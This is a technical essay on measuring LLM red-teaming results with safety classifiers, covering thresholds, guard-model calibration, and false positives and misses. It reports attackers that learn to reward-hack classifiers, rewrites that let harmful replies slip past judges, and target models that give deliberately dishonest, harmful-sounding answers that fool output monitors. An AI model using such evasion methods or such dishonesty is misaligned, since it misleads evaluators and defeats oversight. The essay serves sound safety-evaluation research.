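The rule can give a poor threshold when scores aren't calibrated. In the thousand-output example, if each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 9, the mistakes add up to 225 at a threshold of 0.2, 135 at 0.5 and 369 at 0.8. The best of the three is 0.5, but the rule gives 0.1. This happens because only 3.6% of the outputs scoring between 0.2 and 0.5 are unsafe, while for calibrated scores the share would be between 20% and 50%. A red team that set the threshold at 0.1 would have at least 180 false alarms.

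Red teams with uncalibrated scores can still use the idea behind the rule. They can label a sample of outputs by hand, add up the losses from errors at several thresholds, and choose the threshold with the lowest total.

### Searching, reporting and filtering

The costs differ between uses of a classifier, so a threshold that suits one may be a poor choice for another.

When people check every flag in a search, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of reading, but a miss may leave a failure unseen. This favours a low threshold, as long as the team has time to read everything that gets flagged. The method in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* adjusts a prompt to make the reply's score worse. Like other searches that follow the raw score, it needs a threshold only to count successes.

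A team that reports a rate should choose the threshold before seeing the results and use the same one for all the models or attacks it compares. Otherwise it could publish 6.9% or 27.5% for the same outputs, whichever it preferred. The threshold that best balances the two kinds of mistake won't necessarily give an accurate rate either. If both kinds count equally, the best of the three thresholds in the example is 0.8, with 49 mistakes in total, but the rate it gives is almost a third too low.

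A filter in a product has to let ordinary conversations through. For the chatbot with 100 unsafe replies in 100,000, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the number of safe replies blocked for each unsafe reply blocked from about 55 to about 17. At 0.8, however, the filter misses 40 of the 100 unsafe replies.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, tested a filter that rechecks an answer after every sentence and can stop it partway. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. A long harmless answer goes through many checks, and one false alarm is enough to stop it. Na chose this threshold to stop harmful answers early, and notes that a product with a strict limit on false alarms would have to accept lower recall.

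A system can also use confidence to decide which cases to leave to a person. When Na's classifier left out the half of cases where its confidence was lowest, its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. But a confidence threshold may not carry over to new data. *UniGuard* (2026) tuned one so that the classifier would decide at least 80% of the cases in a development set by itself. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, without extra training for calibration, it decided only 34% to 42%. People would have had to review about three times as many cases as planned.

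### The second threshold

The minimum probability $r$ in the definition of the flagged failure set is also a threshold, but it applies to inputs rather than outputs. The sets are nested in the same way as $r$ rises.

Suppose a prompt's replies score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 equally often. The classifier flags all of the replies at $t = 0.2$, two thirds at $t = 0.5$ and one third at $t = 0.8$. If $r$ is 50%, the prompt belongs to the flagged failure set at $t = 0.2$ and $t = 0.5$ but not at $t = 0.8$. A red team that reports "prompts that fail at least half the time" therefore has to give both $t$ and $r$.

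The two thresholds interact when a red team makes several attempts at each request and counts any flag as a success. Suppose the target never produces anything unsafe and the classifier's mistakes are independent. With ten attempts per request, the chance of at least one false flag is 89% at a threshold of 0.2, 40% at 0.5 and 10% at 0.8. A false-positive rate that seems tolerable for single outputs can therefore produce a very high failure rate per request.

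### How well calibrated are guard models?

Guard models, such as Llama Guard, are language models trained as safety classifiers. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 public datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for classifying prompts and 11.4% for replies. They note that an ECE above 10% is usually considered poor. The main fault was overconfidence. Several models, including Llama Guard 3, gave most of their verdicts with confidence of 90% to 100%.

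Calibration also varied widely with the source of the text. On replies to jailbreak attacks, the original Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% for replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% for those from another model, Solar. The HarmBench classifier based on Llama 2 had an ECE of 15.1% on HarmBench's own replies and 52.5% on replies from a different test set. Part of the second gap may come from a difference in criteria, since the HarmBench classifier checks for the requested behaviour. Either way, a red team can't assume a score of 0.8 means the same thing for every target.

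A common remedy is temperature scaling. A guard model computes a number $z$ for each text, positive if "unsafe" is the more probable verdict, and turns it into a score with the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Temperature scaling replaces $z$ with $z/T$, where $T$ is a constant fitted to labelled data. Values of $T$ above 1 pull all scores towards 0.5. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81.

This changes neither the ranking of the texts nor any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. But a reply that scored 0.95 would now fall below a threshold of 0.9, so a team that recalibrates its classifier should also reconsider its threshold. Liu and colleagues fitted $T$ on one small dataset and applied it to the others. The average ECE for replies fell slightly for eight of the nine models but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for the ninth, which had been the best calibrated.

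Later guard models have better reported figures. Lek and colleagues measured an average ECE of 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, a strong recent competitor. Na reports 4.3% for a guard that also reads images, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a way to train existing guards to be less sensitive to wording, which also cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%, but the retrained 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of at least 23% on one benchmark. These figures were reported by each method's developers and come from different datasets, so they can't be used to rank the guards. Calibration may also be much worse than on a benchmark when an attacker selects outputs for high scores.

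### Cutoffs in published work

Researchers have used very different thresholds, and often don't explain them. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) selected outputs that a StrongREJECT classifier scored above 0.5, then had people rate how harmful each was from 1 to 5 and counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. Wan and colleagues used the same cutoff of 3 for a model judge. They also tried counting only the top rating as harmful, a stricter convention they attribute to Qi and colleagues (2023).

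| Work | What counts as unsafe | Reason given with the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Toxicity score of at least 0.1 | None |
| Lek and colleagues | Unsafe probability above 0.5 | A standard value; the mix of safe and unsafe text in real use is often unknown |
| Schwinn and colleagues | StrongREJECT score above 0.5 | None |
| *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* | Safety classifier's score above 0.9 | None |
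| Schwinn and colleagues | Human rating of at least 3 out of 5 | Written definitions; level 3 is partial compliance |
| Wan and colleagues | Model judge's rating of at least 3 out of 5 | None |
| Wan and colleagues, stricter version | Only 5 out of 5 | An existing convention |

By the cost rule, the threshold of 0.1 used by Casper and colleagues would mean that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the 0.9 in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* would mean the reverse. Neither team probably chose its threshold on that basis. Casper and colleagues needed toxic examples to train a new classifier, and less than 1% of the target's sentences counted as toxic even at 0.1, so a higher threshold would have left them with fewer examples.

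The two cutoffs of 3 out of 5 also differ in meaning. Schwinn and colleagues' raters had a definition of level 3, which was some relevant information with significant caveats or gaps. The judge that Wan and colleagues used had a definition only for 5, "extremely harmful", so the exact meaning of a 3 is unclear. The choice of cutoff mattered, because the same ratings gave a success rate of 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

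### Scores at the ends of the scale

Another of Wan and colleagues' judges rated replies from 0 to 10, and the success rate it measured stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% whichever cutoff they used. Most of its scores were close to 0 or 10, so moving the cutoff through the middle of the scale changed few verdicts. This stability is convenient for reporting, but it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate, and it gives the red team little control over the balance between misses and false alarms.

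Na found an extreme case in a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, where 99.8% of the scores were practically 0 or 1. When Na limited the false-positive rate to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Ties can explain such a large loss. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 10% of safe replies, and every reply it flags scores exactly 1. No threshold can separate the correct flags from the wrong ones, so the only way to reduce the share of safe replies flagged to 1% is to keep a random tenth of all flags, which also discards nine tenths of the correct ones.

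Running the guard several times and using the share of "harmful" verdicts as the score would still produce mostly 0s and 1s. When Na had the guard write its reasoning again, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed.

### Classifiers that change between versions

Some red teams use a classifier that a company runs on its own servers. Liu and colleagues left these services out of their tests because the scores can't simply be read as probabilities. Some services return a verdict along with the scores. Wan and colleagues used the verdict from OpenAI's Moderation service, so OpenAI chose the cutoff.

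If the company updates the classifier, the same threshold can flag different outputs. Suppose the new version ranks outputs exactly as the old one did but gives higher scores, so that its 0.5 corresponds to the old 0.2. The reported rate in the thousand-output example would rise from 13.5% to 27.5%, although the target hadn't changed. A red team can detect this by rescoring a fixed set of old outputs before each new comparison. If the scores have changed, it has to rescore all the earlier results or choose a new threshold.

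### When a better cutoff helps

A classifier's poor results are sometimes due to a badly chosen threshold. Lek and colleagues tested ShieldGemma 2B, a small guard model from Google, on SafeRLHF, a dataset of replies. At a threshold of 0.5, its F1 score was only 26.19 out of 100. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. But the model ranked the replies well, since the area under its precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds, was 90.94. An area that large is possible only if some other threshold gives an F1 of about 77 or more, so 0.5 was a poor choice for this dataset.

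No threshold can correct a wrong ranking. Suppose a classifier gives 0.8 to a refusal that mentions bombs and 0.3 to a fake news story that could do damage. Any threshold low enough to flag the story will also flag the refusal. Liu and colleagues found a similar fault when they gave guard models harmful requests with blank replies. Blank replies are harmless, but Llama Guard 3 rated them 84% likely to be unsafe on average, apparently because of the requests. A threshold too high to flag the blank replies would also miss any dangerous reply that scored lower.

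If the ranking is random, recall equals the false-positive rate at every threshold. In the thousand-output example, about 10% of the flagged outputs would be unsafe whether the red team flagged 50 outputs or 500. Schwinn and colleagues found rankings close to random on replies to attacks, where one judge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64.

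## What search does to the classifier's false positives

A classifier can be right about almost every ordinary reply and still be wrong about most of the replies that a search returns. The search keeps high-scoring outputs, which include false positives as well as harmful outputs. False positives may be too rare to notice in ordinary use, but a search that goes through thousands of outputs and keeps the top few will collect them. If harmful outputs are rarer than false positives, most of what the search collects will be false positives.

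### Flags from a harmless target

False flags accumulate over repeated attempts, even when the target never produces anything unsafe. If the classifier wrongly flags one safe output in 1,000 and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag in 1,000 samples is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. For 10,000 samples it is above 99.99%.

Suppose the target fails once in 10,000 outputs, and the classifier catches 90% of the failures but also flags 0.1% of safe outputs. A million samples contain 100 unsafe outputs and 999,900 safe ones. The classifier flags 90 of the unsafe outputs and about 1,000 of the safe ones, so only 90 of the 1,090 flags, or about 8%, are real failures.

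Taking more samples doesn't change the 8%, because real and false flags accumulate in the same proportion. It raises the reported success rate per request, but doesn't make any individual flag more likely to be correct.

If the target were less safe and 1% of its outputs were unsafe, about 90% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. As developers make their models safer, a larger share of a red team's flags will be false positives unless the classifier improves too.

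These figures depend on the errors being independent, and often they aren't. Suppose instead that one request in 1,000 always draws a safe reply that the classifier flags, and that the classifier never wrongly flags replies to other requests. The average false-positive rate is still 0.1%, but sampling each request 1,000 times would produce a false flag for only one request in 1,000, instead of 63% of them. This pattern is much worse if an attacker can choose its requests, because some requests produce a false flag every time.

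### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), it began as a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin later reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularized. In red teaming, the measure is the classifier's score, and the search turns it into a target.

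Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both use Manheim and Garrabrant's list of four.

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player. Likewise, the classifier probably overestimates the harmfulness of the highest-scoring of 10,000 replies. Regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to deal with, because a red team that knows the classifier's error rates can discount the score, as in the calculation that gave 8%.

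In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches outputs so unusual that the normal relation between score and harm no longer holds. A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may give almost any score to a string of random characters, so its error rate on ordinary outputs can't be used to estimate its error rate on unusual ones.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the search raises something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better. Hostile prompts and harmful replies can also occur together, and a classifier that has learned this correlation will raise its score as the prompt becomes more hostile, even if the target refuses.

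Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that games the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its results probably do not capture this form, because the models of 2022 were not powerful enough to game the measure. It warns that the results might not hold for models that are.

The damage from selection depends on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model in which the measure is the goal plus an error, $M = G + \xi$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, selecting for a high $M$ does little harm. But if very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, $M$ and $G$ can be negatively correlated among the top scores.

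Suppose an output's score is its harm, on a scale from 0 to 0.4, plus an error that is normally 0 but 0.6 for one output in 1,000. Outputs that score close to 0.4 are about as harmful as outputs get. Outputs that score 0.6 or more are a random sample of all outputs, so if most outputs are harmless, most of these are too. A red team would find more harm by reviewing outputs that score 0.4 than outputs that score 0.9.

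A better classifier postpones the problem, but the improvement may take much more training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measured how much a search could increase a "gold" reward, which stands in for the truth, by selecting replies with an imperfect proxy for it. The best gain followed the curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ as $M$, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, increased 500-fold from 600 to 300,000. If the curve continued, the next improvement of the same size would take another 4,000-fold increase, to about 1.2 billion comparisons. The experiment was not about red teaming, so the numbers may not carry over to safety classifiers.

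### Sampling and training

A search that only samples doesn't change the classifier's false-positive rate, because it draws prompts and replies from the same distributions as before. If the red team has measured the rate on similar outputs, it can predict how many false flags it will get.

Training an attacker against the classifier's score changes the distribution of prompts, which changes the false-positive rate. In the example where one request in 1,000 leads to a false flag, a random search has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An attacker trained on the score can learn to send that request every time, which raises the rate to 100%. The classifier is unchanged, and a test on ordinary outputs would still give a rate of 0.1%.

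Training also exploits errors that random sampling would probably never find. If only one prompt in a billion draws a wrongly flagged reply, 10,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it. A trained attacker can reach that prompt in steps if prompts similar to it score slightly higher than their neighbours.

Many methods fall between these two cases. Perez and colleagues' resampling method, for instance, does not train the attacker, but it could still multiply false positives by giving them to the attacker as examples.

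### Attackers that learned the wrong lesson

In an ablation experiment, Lee, Kim and colleagues tested what happens when their GFlowNet attacker learns from a poorly matched classifier. They normally used Llama Guard to score replies from Llama-2-7b-chat, a target trained to refuse harmful requests. For this test, they used a hate speech classifier for the reward instead, then scored the results with Llama Guard.

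The attacker had learned to produce false positives in the hate speech classifier. Three of its four published prompts ask for ways to exterminate, poison or torture people with made-up names, and the fourth asks for a video with Nazis. The target refused all four in almost the same words. The hate speech classifier scored these exchanges 0.90, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.72, while Llama Guard scored none of them above 0.02.

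Lee, Kim and colleagues call this reward hacking, the general term for when a trained system scores well on its reward without meeting its designers' real objective. Two ordinary reinforcement-learning methods had the same problem with this classifier, so it wasn't specific to GFlowNets.

The hate speech classifier was useful when the team used it with GPT-2 and Dolly, older models with little or no safety training. Many of the replies they print from those models are openly racist, so the attacker had plenty of real failures to find. Llama-2 refused, which made false positives the easier source of reward.

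Switching to Llama Guard reduced the problem, and some of the printed replies to the resulting attacks actually comply. But four examples don't give a false-positive rate for either classifier. Llama Guard also judged the final attacks on Llama-2, so the ablation doesn't show how many of Llama Guard's own mistakes an attacker could learn to exploit. The same problem can occur with a different kind of harm. Casper and colleagues trained attackers against a classifier meant to detect false claims, and the attackers learned to elicit abusive nonsense.

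A classifier's errors can mislead an attacker even when the scores stay below the threshold. The gibberish that Kwon and colleagues had to filter out scored only 0.2 or 0.3, well below the 0.5 needed for a success. Without the filter, both versions of the GFlowNet they tried settled on gibberish and found no successful attacks, while with the filter the two versions found 67 and 108 distinct ones. A red team that looked only at flagged outputs would have seen none in the unfiltered runs and might have concluded that the target was safe.

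Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged the general risk in December 2024. They used automatic graders both to reward and to evaluate their attacker, so the attacker could be counted as successful for finding a weakness in the grader instead of the target. They called this an open problem and said they had only anecdotal evidence that narrower grading questions help.

In their own experiments, an attacker rewarded only by OpenAI's Moderation classifier succeeded 96% of the time by that classifier, but its success rate was zero when they checked whether the replies met the specific goal set for each attack. This doesn't prove that any flags were false, because the second test is much narrower and the replies could still have been unsafe in some other way.

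Adding the goal to the reward helped less than one might expect. The single-step version of Beutel and colleagues' method succeeded 89% of the time when scored by Moderation but 15% when scored against the goals, and the multi-step versions reached only 3% against the goals. Because the reward averaged the two scores, an attacker could ignore the goal and still earn half of the maximum, which they note often happened. Multiplying the scores would have given no reward for a reply that scored zero on either one, but it might also have left the attacker with too little reward to learn from.

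### When people check the flags

Someone has to read the flagged outputs to find out how many flags are real. Schwinn and colleagues did this on a large scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML 2026). They used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to attack four openly available models: two versions of Gemma 3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-32B.

They used five kinds of attack. Direct prompting sends the plain request repeatedly. GCG is the attack that Wan and colleagues used, and GCG-REINFORCE is a version that uses a judge's scores to choose the added string of characters. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts with random changes to the spelling and keeps the output that a judge rates most harmful. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure.

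Only some of these attacks use the judge's feedback and so can select for its errors. Best-of-N can collect false positives by making many attempts, and GCG-REINFORCE can learn to cause them. Schwinn and colleagues class the other three as not using a judge's feedback, although they also describe PAIR, one of the three, as using it.

A StrongREJECT classifier scored every output, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. Of the 6,642 labelled outputs, the team labelled 2,370 and hired labellers did the other 4,272. The hired labellers had to pass a ten-question quiz, and the team reviewed 90 of their assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. Labellers saw the original harmful request, not the attacker's altered version, and rated how far the reply complied with it. A reply could count as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice.

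The team then gave the labelled outputs to four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The main comparison used a balanced set of 2,746 outputs, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was only a little higher, reported as 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption. The HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45% of Llama's replies to direct prompts and 58% of the larger Gemma's.

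The near-random areas under the ROC curve mentioned earlier, which no change of threshold could fix, came from JailJudge's scores on Llama's replies. The area was lowest for GCG-REINFORCE, at 0.48, and highest for GCG, at 0.64. This order makes sense because an attack that learns from a judge's scores should be harder to judge than one that doesn't, but the figures cover only one judge and one target. Replies from larger models such as Qwen tended to be easier to classify.

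Human ratings of how harmful the flagged outputs were stayed roughly level as the attacks ran longer, which suggests that the attacks were improving something other than harm. But the StrongREJECT filter had already removed most refusals, including those from the early stages, so the attacks could have been getting past more refusals without any change in the outputs that remained. Schwinn and colleagues make a similar point.

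They also multiplied each attack's success rate by the precision of its flags, which can reverse a ranking. An attack with a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 10% falls to 9%, while one with a rate of 40% and a precision of 50% falls to 20%. In the case they illustrate, Best-of-N had the highest reported rate and the lowest adjusted rate. Multiplying by precision removes false flags but doesn't add the failures the judge missed, so the adjusted rates may be too low.

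### Near chance, but on which outputs?

Schwinn and colleagues report that judges perform "on average only slightly better than a random coin-flip". This is true of the outputs the researchers labelled, but another judge had already given all of them a high score, so most of the easiest cases, such as plain refusals, were missing.

Suppose a second classifier has the same error rates as the one in the thousand-output example, so each flags 85 of the 100 unsafe outputs and 36 of the 900 safe ones.

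| Second classifier's results | Unsafe outputs flagged | Safe outputs passed | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all 1,000 outputs | 90 of 100 (90%) | 855 of 900 (95%) | 92.5% |
| On the 135 that the first classifier flagged | 85 of 90 (94%) | 9 of 45 (20%) | 57% |

On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of the two rates. The second classifier's accuracy falls from 92.5% to 57% only because the first classifier selected the outputs. A good classifier can therefore score 57% on a filtered set if it shares many of the first one's mistakes.

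This helps explain why earlier studies found much better agreement. The HarmBench classifier matched human labels on 93.2% of replies in its developers' test and 97% in Wan and colleagues' comparison, and neither set was limited to replies that another judge had flagged. But on the 122 replies in Wan and colleagues' comparison that at least one surrogate had flagged, the classifier was right only about 80% of the time.

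Selection probably doesn't account for the whole difference. The studies also used different target models, attacks and labelling rules, and nobody has labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT rejected in Schwinn and colleagues' experiment. Those labels would show how well the four judges perform on all outputs and how many real failures StrongREJECT removed.

The filter doesn't weaken the paper's evidence about precision, because precision is measured only on flagged outputs. The paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless outputs. Its percentages, 78% harmful and 22% harmless, appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The paper also says that the number of outputs decreases as the harm rating rises, which fits the counts but not the percentages. By the human labels, only about one in five of the outputs StrongREJECT flagged in this collection was harmful. That share depends on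 how many outputs the team chose from each attack and model, so it isn't an estimate for red teaming in general.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged output had an independent 22% chance of being a real failure, five would include at least one real failure 71% of the time, and ten would do so 92% of the time. If the judge keeps flagging the same harmless kind of reply, extra flags raise that chance much less. Someone still has to read the flagged outputs to know which are real failures.

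ReliableBench is a set of the 41 requests that judges handled best, and their average accuracy on it rises to 70%. Some of that gain comes from choosing the requests with the same labels used to measure accuracy. A red team that used only these requests would get more reliable scores but would no longer test the harms that are hardest to judge.

### Replies that only sound harmful

The target model can also cause false positives. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues describe models that answer a harmful request with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or otherwise harmless in practice. A user who asked how to make a weapon might get detailed, confident instructions that don't work.

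This behaviour differed unpredictably between models, even within the same family, and the team found no apparent cause. More capable models were better at it. The replies fooled every monitor the team tested that reads only a model's output.

A target like this can make an ineffective attack look successful. In the thousand-output example, a red team can expect a refusal to score low. But a dishonest reply has the same tone and detail as a harmful one, so a search that selects or rewards high scores won't filter it out. Panfilov and colleagues compare the effect on malicious users to a honeypot, a decoy that keeps an attacker busy, but it may waste a red team's time too.

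Whether these replies are false positives depends on whether the criterion is compliance or harm. Schwinn and colleagues' labels measured compliance, so their labellers could count a convincing but useless recipe as harmful. If replies had to be useful to count as harmful, the share of correct flags in their collection might be even lower than 22%.

Experts could test whether the instructions work, at the cost described earlier. Panfilov and colleagues found a cheaper check. They reliably detected the dishonest replies with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of its text. A developer can use probes on its own models, but an outside team that sees only the replies can't. A probe is also a surrogate, so an attacker trained against its score might learn to exploit its mistakes too.

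### A second classifier for the evaluation

A natural remedy is to search with one classifier and measure success with another. An attacker that has learned to exploit the first classifier's mistakes should then score poorly in the evaluation, unless the second classifier makes the same mistakes.

For the target that fails once in 10,000 outputs, only 8% of the first classifier's flags were real. Suppose a second classifier also catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one safe output in 1,000. If its errors are independent of the first one's, about 99% of the outputs that both flag will be real. If it repeats half of the first classifier's false positives, only 14% will be real. The second classifier is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone doesn't show how much it will help.

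An overlap of one half is realistic, because HarmBench's search classifier shared about half of its errors with the main classifier, counting both missed failures and false flags.

In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami evaluated their attacks with a larger model from the same LaMDA family because they expected the attacks to overfit to the training classifier. They generated 200 prompts with each method and measured the share that were unique and drew an unsafe reply.

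| Method | Training classifier | Evaluation classifier, prompt and reply | Evaluation classifier, reply only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 71% | 33% | 12% |
| With a penalty for unnatural prompts | 94% | 86% | 62% |
| Score based on the reply alone during training | 24% | 42% | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10% | 11% | 12% |

The basic method's rate fell by more than half under the evaluation classifier, and some of the replies that had counted as unsafe were fragments of computer code. The rate fell again when the evaluation classifier saw only the reply, which suggests that toxic prompts had been raising the scores of harmless replies. The last column may undercount failures, because a reply such as "I agree" can be unsafe only in the context of its prompt.

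Hiding the prompt from the classifier during training removed this shortcut. That method did better under the evaluation classifier than under the training one. A red team can sometimes prevent a known type of error by changing what the classifier reads, without a more accurate classifier.

The experiment also contains a probable case of shared error. One method trained a language model to write the prompts, and all of its prompts and 94% of the replies were in German. The safety classifiers were trained mostly on English and were less accurate in other languages. The evaluation classifier counted 24% of the attempts as successful when given the original replies, but only 19% when the team first translated them into English. The larger classifier had apparently repeated some of the smaller one's mistakes, and the team caught them only because it suspected a problem with German. Some of the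 difference may not be error, because translation could also have removed some real harm.

Adding more judges doesn't solve this either. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement among their judges with a concordance score,

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of judges that call an output harmful. The score is 1 if the judges are unanimous and 0 if they split evenly. For several requests it was close to 1 although the judges were usually wrong.

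They also checked how often each judge was right about outputs that all the other judges had misclassified. Three of the judges were right about only 17%, 30% and 23% of these outputs, compared with 54%, 59% and 51% overall. The judges may misread the same replies, or they may all flag too much. Either way, a majority vote would keep many of the mistakes.

An evaluation classifier also stops being independent if the team uses it to choose settings. Wichers and colleagues ran 500 to 1,000 trials per method to find good settings. A team that runs that many trials and keeps the setting with the best evaluation score is also selecting for the evaluation classifier's mistakes. The team can avoid this by fixing the settings first, then having people label a random sample of new flagged outputs.

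## Failures the classifier does not see

Given enough time, a red team can find every false positive by reading the flagged outputs. Finding the misses requires reading the unflagged outputs, of which only about one in 87 is unsafe in the thousand-output example. Perez and colleagues call misses "even worse" than false positives because they can lead a red team to overlook a whole kind of failure.

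### How misses change the search

When the classifier misses a failure, the red team doesn't record it. The miss also affects which prompts come next if the search learns from the classifier's score, but not if the red team draws its prompts at random.

Suppose a target will write both bomb instructions and fake news, and the classifier scores the instructions 0.9 and the fake news 0.1. In Perez and colleagues' resampling method, with $T = 0.1$, a question that led to bomb instructions is about 3,000 ($e^{8}$) times as likely to become an example for the attacker as one that led to fake news. Their reinforcement-learning reward is 2.3 for the instructions and 0.1 for the fake news. A harmless reply that also scores 0.1 gets the same reward as the fake news, so the reward does not train the attacker to elicit one over the other.

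After some training, the attacker will hardly ever ask for fake news. The red team then can't recover these failures by lowering the threshold on its stored outputs, because the search never produced them.

Rewarding variety helps only partly. Rainbow Teaming would keep trying the misinformation cells of its grid, but if the classifier can't recognise a successful attack there, the cells stay empty, and the red team may conclude that the target resists misinformation requests.

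Retraining the target can make the problem harder to notice. Suppose a test produces 200 unsafe replies, 100 with bomb instructions and 100 with fake news stories, and the classifier flags 90 of the bomb instructions and 10 of the fake news stories. If the developer trains the target to stop giving exactly the flagged replies, 100 unsafe replies remain, 90 of them fake news. The classifier flags none of these, so the measured number of failures falls from 100 to zero, while the true number falls from 200 to 100.

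### Changes of style

The easiest gaps to predict are missing categories, because the red team can compare the classifier's categories with its own policy. OpenAI's Moderation service, for example, has no category for misinformation. A classifier can also miss harm in a category it covers if the text looks different from its training data.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested this with 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies that three people had already labelled. A language model rewrote each reply as a bulleted list, a news report and a story, keeping the meaning. To check that the rewriting hadn't removed the harm, the team had people label the new versions without seeing the old labels. The new labels matched the old ones for at least 99% of the replies in each style.

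The table gives the share of harmful replies that each of four safety classifiers missed.

| Classifier | Original replies | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The largest increase, 24 percentage points, was for the HarmBench classifier, which missed 18 of the 50 harmful stories, compared with 6 of the harmful original replies. It also wrongly flagged fewer harmless stories than harmless original replies. In total, it flagged 55 of the 100 original replies but only 39 of the stories, so a target that answered in stories would have looked considerably safer even though its replies were just as harmful. Llama Guard 3 didn't miss more of the harmful stories, but it wrongly flagged nine harmless stories, compared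 with six harmless original replies. With only 50 harmful replies, a difference of two percentage points is a single reply and means very little.

Eiras and colleagues also tried changes designed to fool the classifiers, again leaving the harmful content in place. Under two of the three kinds of change, WildGuard missed all 50 harmful replies. Ordinary accuracy testing had not revealed this weakness, since WildGuard had scored 93% on the original replies, the highest of the four classifiers. They warn that a low attack success rate measured with such a classifier could create "a false sense of security".

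### Other languages, long conversations and actions

Red teams often check a classifier in one language and use it in several. For *Lumen-bench* (2026), a native Portuguese speaker labelled 83 Portuguese replies to check a model judge. The judge identified 19 of the 24 replies that the speaker labelled as complying with the request. Nobody made the same check in Hindi or Mandarin, so the judge's recall in those languages is unknown.

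Harm can also build up over a conversation. A user might ask about a chemical in one message, a container in the next and a crowded building in the third, and each answer could look harmless by itself. A classifier that reads one answer at a time cannot connect them. Perez and colleagues found that classifiers that ignored the dialogue history, such as Google's Perspective API, had poor accuracy even on offensive language.

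An AI agent may cause harm through a series of actions, such as opening a customer list, copying it and sending it to an outside address. *SIRAJ* (2025) reports that a model judge agreed with human labels on 94 of 100 action sequences by agents running on GPT-5-mini. This agreement rate doesn't separate misses from false alarms. If 20 of the 100 sequences were unsafe, the judge's recall could be anywhere from 70%, if all six disagreements were misses, to 100%, if all six were false alarms.

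*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) measures recall only on episodes in which an attack is known to have succeeded, and precision only on failed attacks and tasks that contained no attack. Measuring recall this way takes little work, because nobody has to search the unflagged episodes for misses. However, the measurement covers only the kinds of attack that the testers thought to include.

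### Recall on 596 human-labelled replies

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the precision and recall of the HarmBench classifier with those of three small open models given a short grading prompt. The comparison used the 596 replies that Mazeika and colleagues had used to check the classifier, with the majority verdict of three people as the reference label for each reply. The figures imply that people had labelled about 270 of the replies, or 45%, as harmful, which is enough to calculate the failure rate each judge would have reported.

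| Judge | Precision | Recall | Failure rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The smallest judge flagged about 18 replies, and 16 of those were harmful. A red team that checked every flag would find only two mistakes and might decide the judge was excellent, although the judge had missed about 254 harmful replies. Gao also found that deliberate changes to a reply could make both kinds of judge pass harmful content they had previously flagged.

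The comparison probably makes the HarmBench classifier look better than it is, because its developers had used the same replies to track its progress. It may also understate how well model judges in general can perform, because Gao didn't tune the prompts or test any of the leading commercial models.

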